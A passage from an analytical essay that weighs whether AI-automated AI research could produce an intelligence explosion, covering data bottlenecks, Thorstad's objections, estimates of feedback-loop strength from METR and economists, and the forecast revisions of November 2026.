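AI may also run short of data. According to the GovAI paper, the public internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Practice on problems whose answers can be checked can make up for this in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but less so in law or nursing. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists argue that automated researchers would generate artificial data and practice environments, then invent a way of learning that needs as little experience as a person does.

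Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked hard for a bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating and is still sceptical that one exists, but expects the need for data to slow progress.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for an explosion in only some abilities. The loop needs just the "narrow" ones that help to find better algorithms. These could take off while the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improved at an ordinary pace, because data for them stayed scarce. Most people would notice the explosion only in mathematics, software and other areas where a computer can check the results, and it would fall short of the singularity hypothesis.

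### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the intelligence explosion hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. The other four are that ideas get harder to find, some part of the system becomes a bottleneck, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power have usually produced small increases in performance.

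He is right about the burden of proof. Good's argument did not specify how large each improvement would be, and METR's assessment is evidence of feedback but not yet of runaway feedback.

Thorstad's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, though, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, which implies an *r* of around 5. On these figures, progress would have sped up enormously if chips could have done their own research.

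So whether AI-run research explodes or fades out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the workforce grows. According to the GovAI paper, the number of American researchers took seventy years to grow a hundredfold, whereas an automated workforce would do so within months or years at the present rate of efficiency gains. Still, returns to research are lower in most industries than in chips, and *r* for AI software seems to be much closer to 1.

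The objection about computing power depends on how we measure performance, as the earlier chess example showed. For an explosion, the useful measure is how much research a system gets done, and improving the AI might increase that by more or less than its test scores suggest.

Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. A software-only explosion doesn't need more chips, but it must eventually reach the limits of existing ones. Nobody knows whether software could become ten times or a million times more efficient before then. With *r* = 2, the worked example needs about eleven doublings, a factor of around 2,000, to reach ten times its starting pace. With *r* = 1.2, it needs 33 doublings, a factor of roughly ten billion. A limit between those two factors would allow the explosion at *r* = 2 but prevent it at *r* = 1.2.

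### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The equation assumes full automation, which has not happened, but another approach is to measure how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues break it into three links, in which more research effort makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort. Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

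They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From what AI companies have reported about their engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be. They think the gain per point has been rising lately and might reach 15% soon. Two of the economists, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

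Naam, a science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, was much more sceptical in September 2026. He concluded that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing, and that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects very fast progress, and he admits he could be wrong.

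Naam published on 27 September. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, and it allows a rough check. In a model like the economists', a loop with a fraction *k* of the threshold strength doesn't run away, but it does amplify whatever progress comes from outside. If staff and computing power keep growing steadily, the long-run growth of software is

1 / (1 − *k*)

times what it would be without the loop. This is the formula for neutrons in a reactor that has not yet gone critical.

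| How much stronger the loop would have to be | *k* | Software progress compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1.1 times as fast |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| 1.7 times (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.6 | 2.5 times as fast |

If Naam is right, AI should be making software progress 10–25% faster. METR's central figures imply that AI has raised Anthropic's overall pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of nearly 60%. Part of that progress comes from growing computing power, which AI did not accelerate, so the effect on software alone must be larger, perhaps 80–100%, which would put *k* at about 0.45 to 0.5. To produce an explosion, the loop would then need to be roughly twice as strong as it is now, rather than the five to ten times that Naam's estimate implies.

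The later data therefore count against Naam's number, but not conclusively. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and his estimate would still hold at the low end. The share METR attributes to AI is a guess. Part of the speed-up could also be a single gain from the arrival of useful coding agents, which would look like a strong loop under the steady-growth formula. OpenAI's pretraining loss is also inconclusive, since its rapid fall may just reflect catching up.

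His broader conclusion is better supported than his number, because on either estimate the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in the autumn of 2026. But the relevant quantity is rising, and a twofold shortfall would take much less growth to close than a tenfold one.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has grown doubtful that the safety debate should centre on an explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay, which he had published on his blog, he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one. That may be true, but whether such systems arrive in two years or fourteen matters to anyone who has to prepare for them.

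### The forecasts and their record

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and models the automation of AI research, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

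The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even more abruptly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

Earlier forecasts have often been wrong, in both directions. Good's guess of 1978 was far too early, and so was Lenat's joking date in 1994 for Cyc to start learning mostly by itself. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff calculated that if AI ran Moore's law and each doubling of computer speed took half as long as the last, starting from two years, speed would become infinite in four years. The arithmetic was sound, but AI didn't take over the research. In recent years the errors have mostly gone the other way, and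 Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Davidson was more careful about uncertainty in his earlier forecast, which a commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises. He estimated that going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The interval is wide because small differences in the returns to research change the answer so much.

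The agreement among the November forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project's main reason for the change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Patel begins his case with METR's assessment of Anthropic and thanks Thomas Larsen, who has written for the AI Futures Project, for working with him on the essay. If AI contributed much less to Anthropic's faster pace than METR thinks, several of the forecast dates would have to be later.
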